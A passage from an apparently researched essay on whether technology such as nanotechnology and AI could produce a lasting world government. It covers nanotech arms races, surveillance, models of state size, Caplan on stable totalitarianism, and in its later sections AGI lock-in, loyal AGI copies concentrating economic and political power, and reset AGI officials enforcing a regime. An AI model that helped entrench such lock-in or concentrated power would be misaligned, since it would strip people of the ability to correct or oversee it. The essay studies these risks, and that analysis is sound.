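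Gubrud concluded that the world would ultimately need "an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime". He did not want a world government that could become a tyranny. Countries would keep their local laws, agree on common rules, cooperate militarily and let in inspectors, who would look for masses of weapons and the plants to make them, which are easier to find than a single assembler. He also wanted a treaty against weapons in orbit, continued nuclear disarmament, and agreement on who owns the resources of the sea and space before anyone could exploit them.

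His own numbers make this hard to achieve. If a country can rearm in a day, inspectors can give at most a day's warning. Either the other countries would need their own machines ready to start, which would bring back the race, or the regime would need a force that could stop the offender within hours. A regime with such a force would be close to a world government.

### A surveillance network in 2050

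Bostrom (2000), in *The World in 2050*, imagined a society that had chosen to watch everyone. The essay is written as a BBC virtual-reality discussion broadcast on 14 August 2050. The guests are Emily Brown, who runs Cisco Systems; Chun Ten, technology editor of *The Economist*; and Neil Brigge, a philosopher and a director of the Foresight Institute. Bostrom warned readers not to rely much on the dates.

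In this future, nobody has built a defence against malicious self-copying machines, and only a global surveillance network stops terrorists from making an assembler. Chun explains that much of the network already existed, because companies watched their customers, the police watched public places and armies watched foreign countries. Gnat-sized cameras and face recognition joined these systems. Politicians agreed to the network partly because betting markets had given them better forecasts of the danger, and partly because engineered viruses had killed millions in the 2010s and 2020s.

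Chun supports the network because he thinks one madman with nanotechnology would mean "game over", so the only safe course is to limit how many powers have it. He wants citizens to be able to watch the watchers, much as Brin had recommended two years earlier. Emily says people have got used to having no secrets, as people do in a nudist colony. She says they became more tolerant because everyone turned out to have similar little vices, and that the streets are safer.

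Emily nevertheless thinks the leading countries profit unfairly from their monopoly and owe the people they exclude much more compensation than they pay. Neil doubts that the network can keep working, because someone may invent a way to hide from it. Intelligence agencies already want to monitor and prevent research into such methods, but nobody can say in advance which research might lead to one, so the list of forbidden subjects could grow without limit. He adds that the betting markets can't help, because nobody can collect on a bet that civilisation will end.

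Emily would prefer to pause experiments on uploading and some AI research. Neil, who speaks last, thinks people need greater-than-human intelligence to build real defences, so they should work towards it as fast as they can. He sees the network as a temporary measure that people would have to rely on for longer if they slowed down.

None of the guests explains who runs the network. Chun credits international law and order, but he also speaks of several powers that have nanotechnology, so this does not seem to be a full world government. His demand for openness also conflicts with the network's purpose. If citizens can watch everything the authorities do, they can watch the authorities' assembler laboratories and learn how to build an assembler. Some laboratories would have to stay closed, so citizens could not watch the people with the most dangerous machines. Bostrom returned to preventive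 surveillance in 2019 with the vulnerable world hypothesis.

### A lock on every factory

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small organisation based in New York, wanted to control the machines so that nobody would have to watch everyone. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, described a "personal nanofactory" about the size of a microwave oven, with all its molecular tools fixed inside. It would work like this:

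1. A designer makes up a product from ready-made blocks of about a billion atoms each. The blocks can contain motors or computers, but they are too big for anyone to build new molecular tools out of them, and the design software can refuse to work with smaller ones.
2. A central authority checks the design, mostly by computer, and adds it to a global catalogue. It can attach conditions, so that only a doctor can order certain medical tools, for example.
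3. When the owner asks for a product, the factory contacts a central controller and builds only designs that carry the right cryptographic signature.
4. If someone tries to open the factory, it reports the attempt and the police arrest them. If it loses its connection, it could disable itself permanently.

The catalogue includes the nanofactory itself. People could therefore copy it freely, and each copy would have the same restrictions.

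Phoenix and Treder wanted these factories to be plentiful because people who could not get one would steal one or develop their own. A second, independent project would be easier and more dangerous than the first. CRN therefore favoured an "early, closely guarded, international development program", according to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003).

It also thought there was little time. In the FAS Public Interest Report (2003), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix guessed that a project that would have cost billions of dollars then might cost only $100 million a decade later, which many companies could afford. Countries with their own programmes would also be less willing to join a common one. KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) reports a warning from CRN's director that a global administration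 might take twenty years to set up, while the technology might arrive in ten or fifteen.

CRN had no indispensable material to control, as the planners of 1946 had with uranium, so it relied on a lock on each factory. The lock makes surveillance much easier because each factory reports on its own activity. But the authority would still have to find anyone who was building an unlocked factory from scratch, and anyone who broke the lock could make unrestricted factories and give them away. Phoenix and Treder thought existing cryptography could make the controls "virtually unbreakable", but that is a demanding standard for a device kept in millions of kitchens.

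Treder said that CRN wanted to prevent any one country, bloc or corporation from monopolising the technology, but whoever ran the catalogue could stop a disobedient country from making medicines or spare parts. Even without an army or taxes, the institution in control would have much of the power of a world government if the world made most of its goods this way. Phoenix and Treder left the design of this institution to later papers.

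*Molecular Manufacturing: Societal Implications of Advanced Nanotechnology* recommends a looser plan that combines an open research programme, with broad cooperation among democracies, and a parallel project to verify arms control. Several governments could still check one another under this plan, but it would work less well on countries that stayed outside it.

### Ban it, classify it or regulate it

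In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, compared a ban, a military monopoly and modest regulation of civilian research. He wanted much lighter rules than CRN did.

Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had suggested in 2000 that people might have to give up some lines of research. Reynolds thought a ban would fail. A ban on assemblers alone would leave nearly all the work leading up to them legal, while a ban that included that work would also prohibit chipmaking and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would have little to look for, since researchers used ordinary computers and microscopes that they often built themselves. And a ban that stopped 99.999% of the research might be worse than none, because a few rogue states would have the technology to themselves.

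Military secrecy has worked before, for a time, but Reynolds described the strange results it can produce. American law treats some facts about nuclear weapons as "born classified", meaning secret from the moment somebody discovers them. In 1953 a scientist who had left the bomb programme wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to say he had worked out something sensitive in his own laboratory, and asked for a safe to keep it in. The letter caused turmoil because he had no security clearance, so it was illegal for him to know what he had discovered. Reynolds expected worse trouble with nanotechnology, since far more people could do the research. He also disliked the idea of the Pentagon deciding who got a secret cure for ageing.

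He preferred the approach that had worked for genetic engineering. In the 1970s biologists paused experiments they thought might be dangerous and met at Asilomar in California to write guidelines. The National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded, and many companies followed them voluntarily. According to the Foresight Institute, a February 1999 workshop that included Reynolds and Drexler led to similar guidelines for nanotechnology. One of them is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in the natural environment.

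Biotechnology may not be a good precedent for nanotechnology. Reynolds himself wrote that the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse rather than accident, whereas the Asilomar rules were meant for scientists who wanted to avoid accidents. The epidemics that early critics feared also turned out not to be a real threat, so the rules never had to stop one. His objection to an imperfect ban also applies to professional ethics, since a code that 99.999% of researchers follow still leaves a few who don't. Under his plan, however, everyone else would have the technology too and could work on countermeasures.

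Robert Freitas's main argument in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006) was that attempts to block nanotechnology research would fail, and would mostly hold back the responsible groups who might have built defences. His study in 2000 had concluded that defences against self-copying machines were feasible but would take a lot of work. Joy had replied that a defensive shield of this kind seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone using it. Joy had a point, since a shield that can destroy machines anywhere on Earth is also a formidable weapon, and somebody has to command it.

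Freitas wanted to ban only the most dangerous machines and regulate the rest according to risk, as governments do with explosives: anyone can buy a highway flare, but only military specialists may have high-yield plastic explosives. Machines that copy themselves could be legal if they were safe by design, for instance if they carried no plans and had to wait for instructions from outside, or if they needed an ingredient that does not occur in nature. National and international sanctions would back up the ban, and monitoring and defences prepared in advance would deal with people who ignored it.

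He also quotes Reynolds's example that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and German missiles later fell on London "rather than the other way around". The example is weaker than it sounds, because the German missiles came from a military programme, and the British law did not stop Britain's government from starting one. The broader argument, like YakWaxx's in 1997, holds only if defences can work.

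### Factories that stay where they are

Drexler's 1986 book described assemblers as something like artificial bacteria. In a 2004 paper that Freitas quotes, Drexler and Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need machines of this kind. They said the tools could stay fixed in place inside a factory, which would not need to move, feed on natural materials or mutate, and would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of such machines.

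Grey goo, by contrast, would have to combine five abilities that CRN listed in one tiny device: moving about, surviving outdoors, carrying a complete set of plans, breaking down whatever it found into usable chemicals, and building copies of itself from them. A factory tool has only the last ability, and only while it is plugged in. Someone could still build grey goo on purpose, but it would be difficult and bring very little military or commercial benefit.

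In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He regretted the catchy name and wished he had told people sooner to picture a bulky desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology while competing with one another.

This removed the fear of an accident, but Bostrom's case for a world government was based on the threat of deliberate attacks. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, Phoenix still thought someone would eventually try to make grey goo, but he expected other dangers to come first.

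One of his examples was a mosquito-like machine that injects a deadly substance. Such a machine does not copy itself, so a small group that wanted to kill everyone would have to make billions of them and deliver them around the world, whereas with grey goo it might need only one that worked. A real mosquito weighs about 2.5 milligrams, so one machine of that size for each of 8 billion people would weigh about 20 tonnes in total. Police would be much more likely to notice 20 tonnes of weapons than a single machine, but 2.5 kilograms would be enough for a million people. People facing this danger rather than grey goo would still want to know who had a nanofactory, but humanity could survive a failure to stop an attack, so they would have less reason to accept a government, however bad, because it promised perfect prevention.

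Gubrud's arms race hardly depends on grey goo either. A nanofactory fixed to a desk can still build another. If each takes a day to copy itself, one becomes a billion in a month, and all of them can then make weapons. This is slower than Gubrud's doubling time of fifteen minutes and gives a rival more time to respond, but a month is still very short for diplomacy.

The same factories could make cheap surveillance devices in enormous numbers. In the FAS Public Interest Report, Phoenix warned that governments, criminals and neighbours could all use them to invade people's privacy. The factories would make it cheaper for any government, including a world government, to watch its people, and would supply the gnat-sized cameras in Bostrom's broadcast.

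By 2014 Phoenix no longer thought that a closely guarded project was the safer way to develop the technology, even though he expected attack with nanofactories to be much easier than defence. He told GiveWell, which was investigating the risk for possible funding, that an open community of hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government project. He thought progress would be more gradual, there would be no military component, and any one country would be less likely to get a dangerous lead. He did not compare either approach with the international programme that CRN had proposed, so he may still have preferred that.

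### How far away is an assembler?

As of December 2026, nobody has built an assembler, a nanofactory, or even a simpler machine that can make a working copy of itself atom by atom.

In 2003 Phoenix had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive by 2033, and thought it might come as early as 2013. The earlier date has passed without it, but researchers have some of the pieces. By the early 1990s IBM had spelled its logo in xenon atoms with the tip of a microscope, and others later built small structures and motors out of DNA. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) described DNA nanotechnology and this kind of microscopy as active fields, but found that academics paid little explicit attention to atomically precise manufacturing.

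These achievements belong to the earliest stage of the progression Carl Feynman described in 1997, from protein-like materials to diamond. Moving atoms on a surface is also much easier than bonding them into a working machine. Much of Phoenix's own list of steps is still missing. After tiny motors would come a "proto-nanofactory" with no onboard computer, which might use a single robot arm. A factory that could copy itself would also need nanoscale computers, assembly lines, and materials that were strong and conductive enough.

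Speed is another obstacle. Phoenix expected the early motors to arrange billions of molecules a second, which he said was still too slow to make anything large quickly. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need about 1.6 million years to make it. Only a very large number of machines working in parallel could do it in a reasonable time. The practical way to get that many is to use machines that build more machines, and nobody has yet made one that can.

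The slow progress does not prove that an assembler is impossible, because hardly anyone has been trying to build one. Phoenix put spending on this work at about $1 million a year in 2014, not counting any secret project. He said scientists who worked on it had faced damage to their careers since the mid-1990s, partly because leaders of the wider nanotechnology industry worried that frightening stories would cost them their funding. A serious programme might make much faster progress, or it might show that the sceptics were right.

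Gubrud also expected AI as capable as people to speed up the design of nanomachines enormously. He argued that AI could bring about the same arms race even without assemblers, because factories that need no workers can build more factories. These factories would double in number much more slowly than molecular machines, but there would be no tired workers or reluctant soldiers to slow the buildup. No country has such factories yet, but AI has advanced far more since 1997 than molecular manufacturing has, so this version of his argument is now more urgent.

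## What limits the size of a state, and which limits technology could move

The Extropians argued mostly about weapons and said little about why states stop growing, which others had long thought about. Aristotle believed that a populous state could hardly have good laws, and Immanuel Kant rejected a world state partly because the technology of his day made one impossible. The best-known economic model of what limits a state's size appeared in 1997, coincidentally the year of the mailing-list dispute.

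### Shared costs and shared laws

Every state needs courts, a currency and usually an army, and much of the cost is the same whether they serve one million people or a hundred million. Spolaore (2012) points out in *The Economics of Political Borders* that a single world government would be most efficient if nothing else mattered. But everyone in a state has to live under the same laws, and people in a larger state usually disagree more about what those laws should be.

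Enrico Spolaore and his fellow economist Alberto Alesina built their 1997 model on this trade-off. Radax (2009), in *The number and size of nations revisited*, restates it. People live evenly spread along a line from 0 to 1. A person's place on the line represents both where he lives and what kind of government he wants, so people who live far apart also disagree. Each state is a stretch of the line with its government in the middle. The symbols are:

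- *g*, the value of a government to somebody whose wishes it fits perfectly
- *a*, the share of that value a person loses for each unit of distance from the government
- *k*, the cost of running one government, whatever the size of the state
- *N*, the number of states

With *N* equal states, the average person is 1/(4*N*) away from the government. Badly fitting laws therefore cost the world *ga*/(4*N*), and its governments cost *Nk*. More states mean laws that fit better but more governments to pay for. The total cost is lowest when

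*N* = √(*ga*/4*k*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *ga*/*k* is 400, which makes the efficient number of states ten. For the formula to give exactly one, *ga*/*k* has to fall a hundredfold, to 4. But a fiftyfold fall is enough, because the number of states must be whole and one state is more efficient than two once the ratio is below 8. A tenfold fall would still leave three states. Radax thinks the model is so abstract that testing it against real data is nearly impossible.

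If people can vote on borders, they end up with √(*ga*/2*k*) states, or about 14 in the example. Voters in a region that secedes consider their own gains but ignore the higher taxes they leave for everyone else. If *ga*/*k* falls to 6, one world state is the best arrangement overall, but about 58% of people would gain if it split in two. So a majority could vote to break up a world government even if it were efficient.

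That result depends on people being spread evenly along the line. When Radax tried other distributions, the efficient number of states rose if people clustered towards the two ends and fell if they clustered in the middle. He also found that voters' tendency to create too many states was very sensitive to the distribution.

### Cheaper government can mean more governments

In this model, cheaper government favours smaller states over a world state, because small groups can afford a government of their own. If machines did the work of officials and soldiers for a quarter of the cost, *k* would fall to a quarter of its value and the efficient number of states would double from ten to twenty. Mature nanotechnology would probably push towards smaller states in this way. But if every state had to buy a defence such as Drexler's active shield, and it cost a small country as much as a large one,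 *k* would rise and larger states would make more sense.

The parameter *a* measures how much people lose by living under laws that suit somebody else. Faster communication does little to reduce this, because the loss has little to do with how long an order takes to arrive. If a Catalan wants Catalonia to be independent, neither a video call to Madrid nor a camera in his street reduces his loss.

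To lower *a*, a government would have to fit its laws to people better. A superintelligence might do this by writing different tax and school rules for every town. It could do less about decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as who may own an assembler. A superintelligent administration would presumably also be cheap to run. If it cut both the cost of government and the loss from badly fitting laws to a tenth, the two changes would cancel out and the model would still give ten states.

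Mind-reading could help a large state keep its unhappy regions. In principle, the regions that benefit from a union could pay the unhappy ones to stay. Spolaore explains that such payments are rare, partly because nobody can objectively measure how much people dislike belonging to a country. Mind-reading might make that possible, and would then expose regions that exaggerated their dislike to get more money.

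It would not ensure that the government kept paying after the region had given up its chance to leave. Italy solved this problem for its German-speaking province of Bolzano by signing a 1971 treaty with Austria that would send disputes to the International Court of Justice. A world government could not do the same, because there would be no other state to sign a treaty with.

How much people's wishes differ can also change. Spolaore notes that religion once strongly influenced borders in the Low Countries, but language later became more important. Governments also try to make their people more alike through schooling, propaganda or violence. A state with the drugs and electrodes that Bostrom described could go much further. But people who could redesign themselves might come to want a much wider range of things than people do now, which would make them harder for a world government to please.

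### When rulers can ignore what people want

Voters did not draw most of the world's borders. Spolaore also considers a ruler who wants to maximize his tax revenue. If he can stay in power with the support of a third of the population, he may profit from a union that most people would like to leave, since he taxes everyone and pays for only one government. If he needs more people's support, smaller states become more attractive to him.

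Surveillance and obedient machines would reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs, which seems to be the most plausible way for the technologies in the 1997 dispute to make states larger. People would dislike distant laws as much as before, but a ruler who could tell who was loyal would no longer have to care. A world government of this kind could function, but it would probably be a bad one.

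The dissatisfied regions might fight. In Spolaore's example, two outer regions want to leave a union, the central region tries to keep them, and both sides buy weapons. The chance of a breakup depends on how much each person in the outer regions loses from unwelcome laws, compared with each person's share of the fixed cost of an independent government. If the two amounts are equal, the chance is 50%. If technology then halves that cost, the chance rises to 80%. But this assumes that both sides can buy equally good weapons. A world government that had the only assemblers could keep regions that would otherwise leave.

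War between states also affects their size. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, assume that citizens of different countries sometimes have disputes, and that the country with the larger army gets more of what is at stake. This makes large countries attractive, because they spread the cost of an army over more taxpayers and have fewer foreigners to get into disputes with. If the chance of conflict is *p* and the amount at stake is *e*, voters choose about √((*g* − *pe*)/2*K*) states, where *g* is the whole cost of distance and *K* is the cost of a government. If *g*/*K* is 400, a peaceful world would have about 14 states. If *pe* rises to half of *g*, the number falls to ten.

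In this model, a world state has no foreigners to defend against, so it spends nothing on defence. The danger of war is therefore a reason to create one, but people may lose sight of that after a few generations without war. Spolaore quotes Ronald Reagan's remark to the United Nations in 1987 that humanity's differences would quickly vanish if aliens threatened it. Grey goo might unite people in the same way, and unlike a foreign army, it would still be a threat after every country had joined.

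### Is a world state inevitable?

Alexander Wendt, a scholar of international relations, thinks that a world state will come whatever the obstacles. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, defines it as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States have no authority above them to protect them, so they arm. A technological lead can win a war, so they keep making weapons more destructive.
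2. As war becomes more costly, states have more reason to organise their security together.
3. People and groups also want recognition. They want others to accept that they count, and that nobody may kill or mistreat them at will. Those who are denied recognition will struggle for it, so no order that withholds it is stable.
4. Recognising one another gradually leads people to identify with a larger group. States begin to defend each other, and finally accept a common authority that can compel them.

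Wendt's world state could be quite loose. Countries could keep their own armies and local politics, and the state would not need a single leader, as long as it could make binding decisions about the use of force and carry them out. He thought the European Union was already close to this on a regional scale.

Wendt's argument depends on recognition because fear of war is not enough to make states unite. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the 17th century that people should obey a common ruler because even the weak can kill the strong. Wendt accepts the philosopher Gregory Kavka's reply that nuclear states differ from Hobbes's individuals because an aggressor cannot expect to survive a nuclear war. States can therefore deter one another, and may prefer a standoff to giving up their independence, as they did in the Cold War. Kavka's reply is weaker against nanotechnology because attacks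 may be hard to trace, and a threat to retaliate works only if the victim can find out who attacked.

The main objection is to the word "inevitable". Shannon (2005) replied, in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, that very little apart from death is beyond human choice. Wendt had become known for arguing that states' conduct depends on how they come to regard one another, and it is hard to see why they could not come to regard one another as permanent, friendly neighbours.

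The desire for recognition has also produced many new states. When colonised peoples wanted Europeans to treat them as equals, most sought independence rather than equal citizenship in an empire. Wendt knows that decolonisation increased the number of states, but gives more weight to the decline in their number over the previous 3,000 years. He was still defending his conclusion in a 2015 talk. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes the subject as returning to mainstream scholarship.

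Wendt took much of the argument about weapons from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. According to Wendt, Deudney compared states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and nuclear states to eggs, because one quick attack can now destroy them. The more destructive weapons become, the larger the area that has to organise its security as a unit. Deudney thought this made some union probable but not certain.

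The union does not need a ruler. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney argued that a world state would be dangerous too, and that countries could instead restrain one another, for example through arms control that made nuclear weapons hard for anyone to use. His model was the early United States, where the states had given up full independence but the central government could not simply overpower them.

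That precedent ended in the Civil War, and Spolaore notes that many people think federalism gave the seceding states the means to fight it. Wendt objects that any such arrangement has no way to deal with a great power that breaks the rules. Mutual restraint also works only on parties to the agreement, so it is better suited to the arms race between equals that Gubrud feared than to Bostrom's problem of small groups, which each country would still have to police at home.

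### What a central government would have to know

Even a government that nobody could resist might govern badly because it knew too little. Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing about the mine. A planner who wanted the same result would have to know which firms could switch to another metal, and at what cost. Those facts are scattered among thousands of people, some of whom could not put what they know into words. Many of the facts would also change before the planner had collected them.

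Hayek was attacking central planning of an economy, which a world government need not attempt. He even favoured an international federation that could stop countries from harming one another, provided it did not direct their economies. But a world government that only bans dangerous technology has a smaller version of the same problem, because the people most likely to recognise a secret factory are those doing research in the field, as the atomic consultants of 1946 realised.

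Artificial intelligence weakens Hayek's argument. Sensors and business records can bring many local facts to one place almost immediately. A learning system can watch people and pick up skills they cannot explain. A superintelligence could presumably use far more of this information than any ministry.

Another obstacle to size is the difficulty of getting people to work together. A group of 10 people has 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while a group of 100 has 4,950. Employees also have interests of their own, which may conflict with their employer's. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, could greatly reduce these problems. If copies of one AGI ran a company and were all loyal to the same person, the company could take over a much larger part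 of the economy than companies do now. A government could staff its ministries in the same way, and its ruler would not have to worry that a provincial governor might rebel.

A computer from 2026 might plan the Soviet economy of 1960 well, but a government with superintelligence would have to plan an economy that had superintelligence too. Suppose a world government controls a tenth of the world's computing power, and independent firms and households use the rest to invent products, bargain and anticipate one another. The government cannot work out in advance everything they will do, because it has only a ninth of their computing power. It could ask them, but they might mislead it. Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce to get easier targets, and clever machines could do this better.

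This reply seems right as long as the other minds are independent. *AGIs as collectives* suggests why they might not be. Once somebody has trained a useful AGI, there are strong incentives to make many copies and let them share what they learn. If copies with the same goals ran every factory and shop, none of them would have a reason to mislead the centre, and the centre would not have to outthink them. The copies would still make most decisions on the spot, because they would be closest to the facts. Hayek would still be right that decisions have to be decentralised, but it would no longer follow that ownership or political power has to be decentralised too.

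Such a world would be hard to distinguish from one with a single owner. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. The planner would be better informed than any government in history, except perhaps about what people want. People often learn what they want only when they have to choose between real alternatives, so a government that offered none would lose some of the information it needed.

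### Places to go

People who dislike a government can sometimes emigrate or secede. According to a review by the Independent Institute, smaller nations and freer trade force governments to compete for citizens and capital, which gives them a reason to improve their laws. A world government would have no such competitors unless it allowed them to exist.

Trade helps small states to survive. Spolaore reports that size raises a country's income more when the country trades little, so a small country that is open to trade can do well. In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, Alesina and Spolaore say that economic integration and political disintegration go together. But *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) reports that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 during the first wave of globalisation, between 1830 and 1914. The number has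 risen during the second wave, since 1950.

A country that depends on trade is also easy to punish with an embargo. A town with an unrestricted nanofactory, sunlight and ordinary raw materials could make its own medicines and spare parts, so an embargo would no longer work and a world government would have to send soldiers or leave the town alone. If the factory built only designs that a central authority had approved, as CRN proposed, the town would be more dependent than before.

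A self-sufficient town can still be attacked with missiles, and a world government would be especially suspicious of one with an assembler, since this is the kind of small group that worried Bostrom in 1997. The government might offer the town some autonomy to keep it from leaving. But in one of Spolaore's models, a small amount of decentralisation may encourage secession, and only a large amount makes it less attractive.

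A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could manage a Martian town from moment to moment. A spacecraft with today's engines takes most of a year to get there, which would give a rebellious settlement some time to prepare. But the first settlers would need supplies from Earth, and people who live in sealed buildings are easy to kill. An independent Mars seems realistic only after the settlers can make everything they need, including defences.

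The nearest star beyond the Sun is just over four light years away, so an order and its reply would take more than eight years. Hanson's colonisation model suggests that a government would have to control launches before the first colonists left. It could also put a copy of its own artificial intelligence on every ship, with the power to enforce the law on arrival. Distance would hinder such a government much less than one run by people, because the copy would not need to wait for orders. It would only need to keep the same goals throughout the journey and for as long as the colony lasted.

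## 2008 to today: would a world regime last, and would that be the danger?

A machine enforcing a government's law on a distant colony would have to keep the same goals for as long as the colony lasted. Human governments struggle to do this even at home, because leaders die and their successors often want something else. Bryan Caplan, an American economist, argued in 2008 that changes of leader had rescued people from some of the worst governments of the twentieth century, but might not do so under a world government.

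### Why the worst regimes ended

Caplan's essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), deals with governments that try to remake human nature by controlling almost every part of life. By the estimates he cites, the Nazis killed about 25 million civilians, the Soviet government about 20 million (probably an undercount) and Mao Zedong's government in China about 65 million. Ordinary dictatorships have been quite durable, but the main totalitarian ones did not last long.

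Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to fail or whether the world had been lucky. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive policy than he did, so Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule for life. Communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and conditions were comparatively good by the time reform began.

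The reforms came from the top. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something close to private farming, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up.

Caplan thinks new leaders softened mainly because freer countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves that people there were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders from seeing this by closing its borders, as North Korea did. But then it could not borrow foreign ideas, and would eventually fall so far behind that other countries could overthrow it at little risk.

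A totalitarian world government would not face that choice. Nobody could compare it with anything better, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind. Caplan adds that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be stable for much the same reason. On his account, people are safe as long as some free countries exist, and a world government is dangerous because it could end all of them at once.

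He did not expect better surveillance alone to make such a regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The person it needed to fear was the secret sceptic inside the party, whom a brain scan might find but street cameras would not. The party could also use genetic tests to exclude people with a tendency to think critically, or drugs that made people docile without making them much less productive. Longer lives would also help the regime last, since a leader who never aged would seldom need a successor.

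Mind-reading may solve less of this problem than Caplan suggests. He says Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear. A scan in 1985 might have shown a loyal Communist who wanted the system to work better. To stop a leader like that, the party would have to keep scanning him after he took office. This would make the regime safer from reformers, but whoever read the results could decide whether the leader stayed.

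### The arithmetic of a thousand years

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, his estimate is 3% if parents can use the screening as they like, and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

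These figures don't quite fit the rest of the essay. If a world state would bring a 25% risk, a total risk of 5% means the chance of ever reaching one is at most 20%. But Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least an even chance, his total should be at least 12.5%. He admits that the numbers involve guesswork, and other people's guesses are much lower. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance below 1%, based on a "highly simplified calculation".

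A regime has at least an even chance of lasting 1,000 years only if its risk of collapse is at most about 0.07% a year, since 0.9993 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about one half. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years. If half of all such regimes lasted that long, the yearly risk would be about 0.9%, and only about one regime in 12,000 would last 1,000 years. But a technology that cut the risk to a tenth would raise the chance to 39%, so the regime would not need near-perfect control.

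The same sums show why Caplan cares about succession. If each leader rules for 25 years, a regime goes through about 40 successions in 1,000 years. To have an even chance of surviving them all, it can run a risk of only about 1.7% at each succession. If each leader rules for 250 years, there are only four successions, and the risk at each can be about 16%.

Longer lives would help a regime last only if nothing else removed its leader first. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. This suggests that most dictators lose power in other ways. Stalin and Mao were unusual because they had already dealt with their rivals, so ageing would be the main remaining threat to rulers like them.

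These calculations all assume that the risk stays the same from year to year. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime could instead use each period of safety to prepare for a longer one. A government whose yearly risk of collapse is 1% in its first century and halves every century after that would probably fall, most likely in the first hundred years. But it would have about a 13% chance of never falling, because the risk shrinks fast enough that later centuries add very little.

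### Officials who never change their minds

Even an immortal dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can change their minds. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described a way around this problem using uploads, the copied human minds that Bostrom had imagined living in a virtual world. Shulman's "superorganism" is a group of related copies willing to die for the group's shared aims.

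A company could save an uploaded worker's mind at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy an hour later. The copies would never get tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks, so groups of uploads who accepted deletion could outbid uploads who wanted to go on living. Some people might readily accept deletion. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

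A government could do the same with loyalty. It would test one mind exhaustively, save it, and make billions of copies to serve as its army, civil service and police. It could assign one of these officials to watch each of the other residents. Each official would work only briefly before a fresh copy of the saved mind replaced it, so none would have time to develop doubts. Shulman saw that such officials could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, a liberal constitution, or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

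They could also help countries that do not trust each other. Each country would send copies of its own inspectors to join a common team. After every inspection, the team would report any violation, then return to its saved state and forget everything else. This would have answered Stalin's objection in 1946 that inspectors would carry home his secrets. Shulman thought countries could extend this arrangement until it covered the whole world and formed a singleton.

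Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, read the argument as support for Yudkowsky's expectation that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. But forgetting has drawbacks. A detective who starts from the same saved state every morning knows yesterday's case only through notes, which somebody can falsify. Identical officials also have identical weaknesses. A plotter who finds an argument or trick that works on one copy can use it on all of them, whereas in an ordinary government he has to win over officers one at a time, and any of them may report him.

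Finnveden and colleagues, including Shulman, later argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make uploads unnecessary. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue its original goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They call this kind of persistence lock-in. They argued that it is feasible but said little about how likely it is.

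The institution would first have to remember its goals. A written constitution cannot cover situations that its drafters never thought of, but the institution could store and consult a whole AGI that understood what they wanted. Computers can preserve the AGI almost perfectly by keeping several copies. Suppose a stored digit has one chance in 1,000 of becoming corrupted. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of getting that digit wrong is about three in a million, and with five copies it is one in 100 million.

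It would be harder to make sure that officials kept following the goals as they learned about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- Officials return often to a state that the institution has thoroughly tested.
- For an important decision, the institution starts many copies of the original AGI, gives them the facts in different orders, and lets them argue before they vote.
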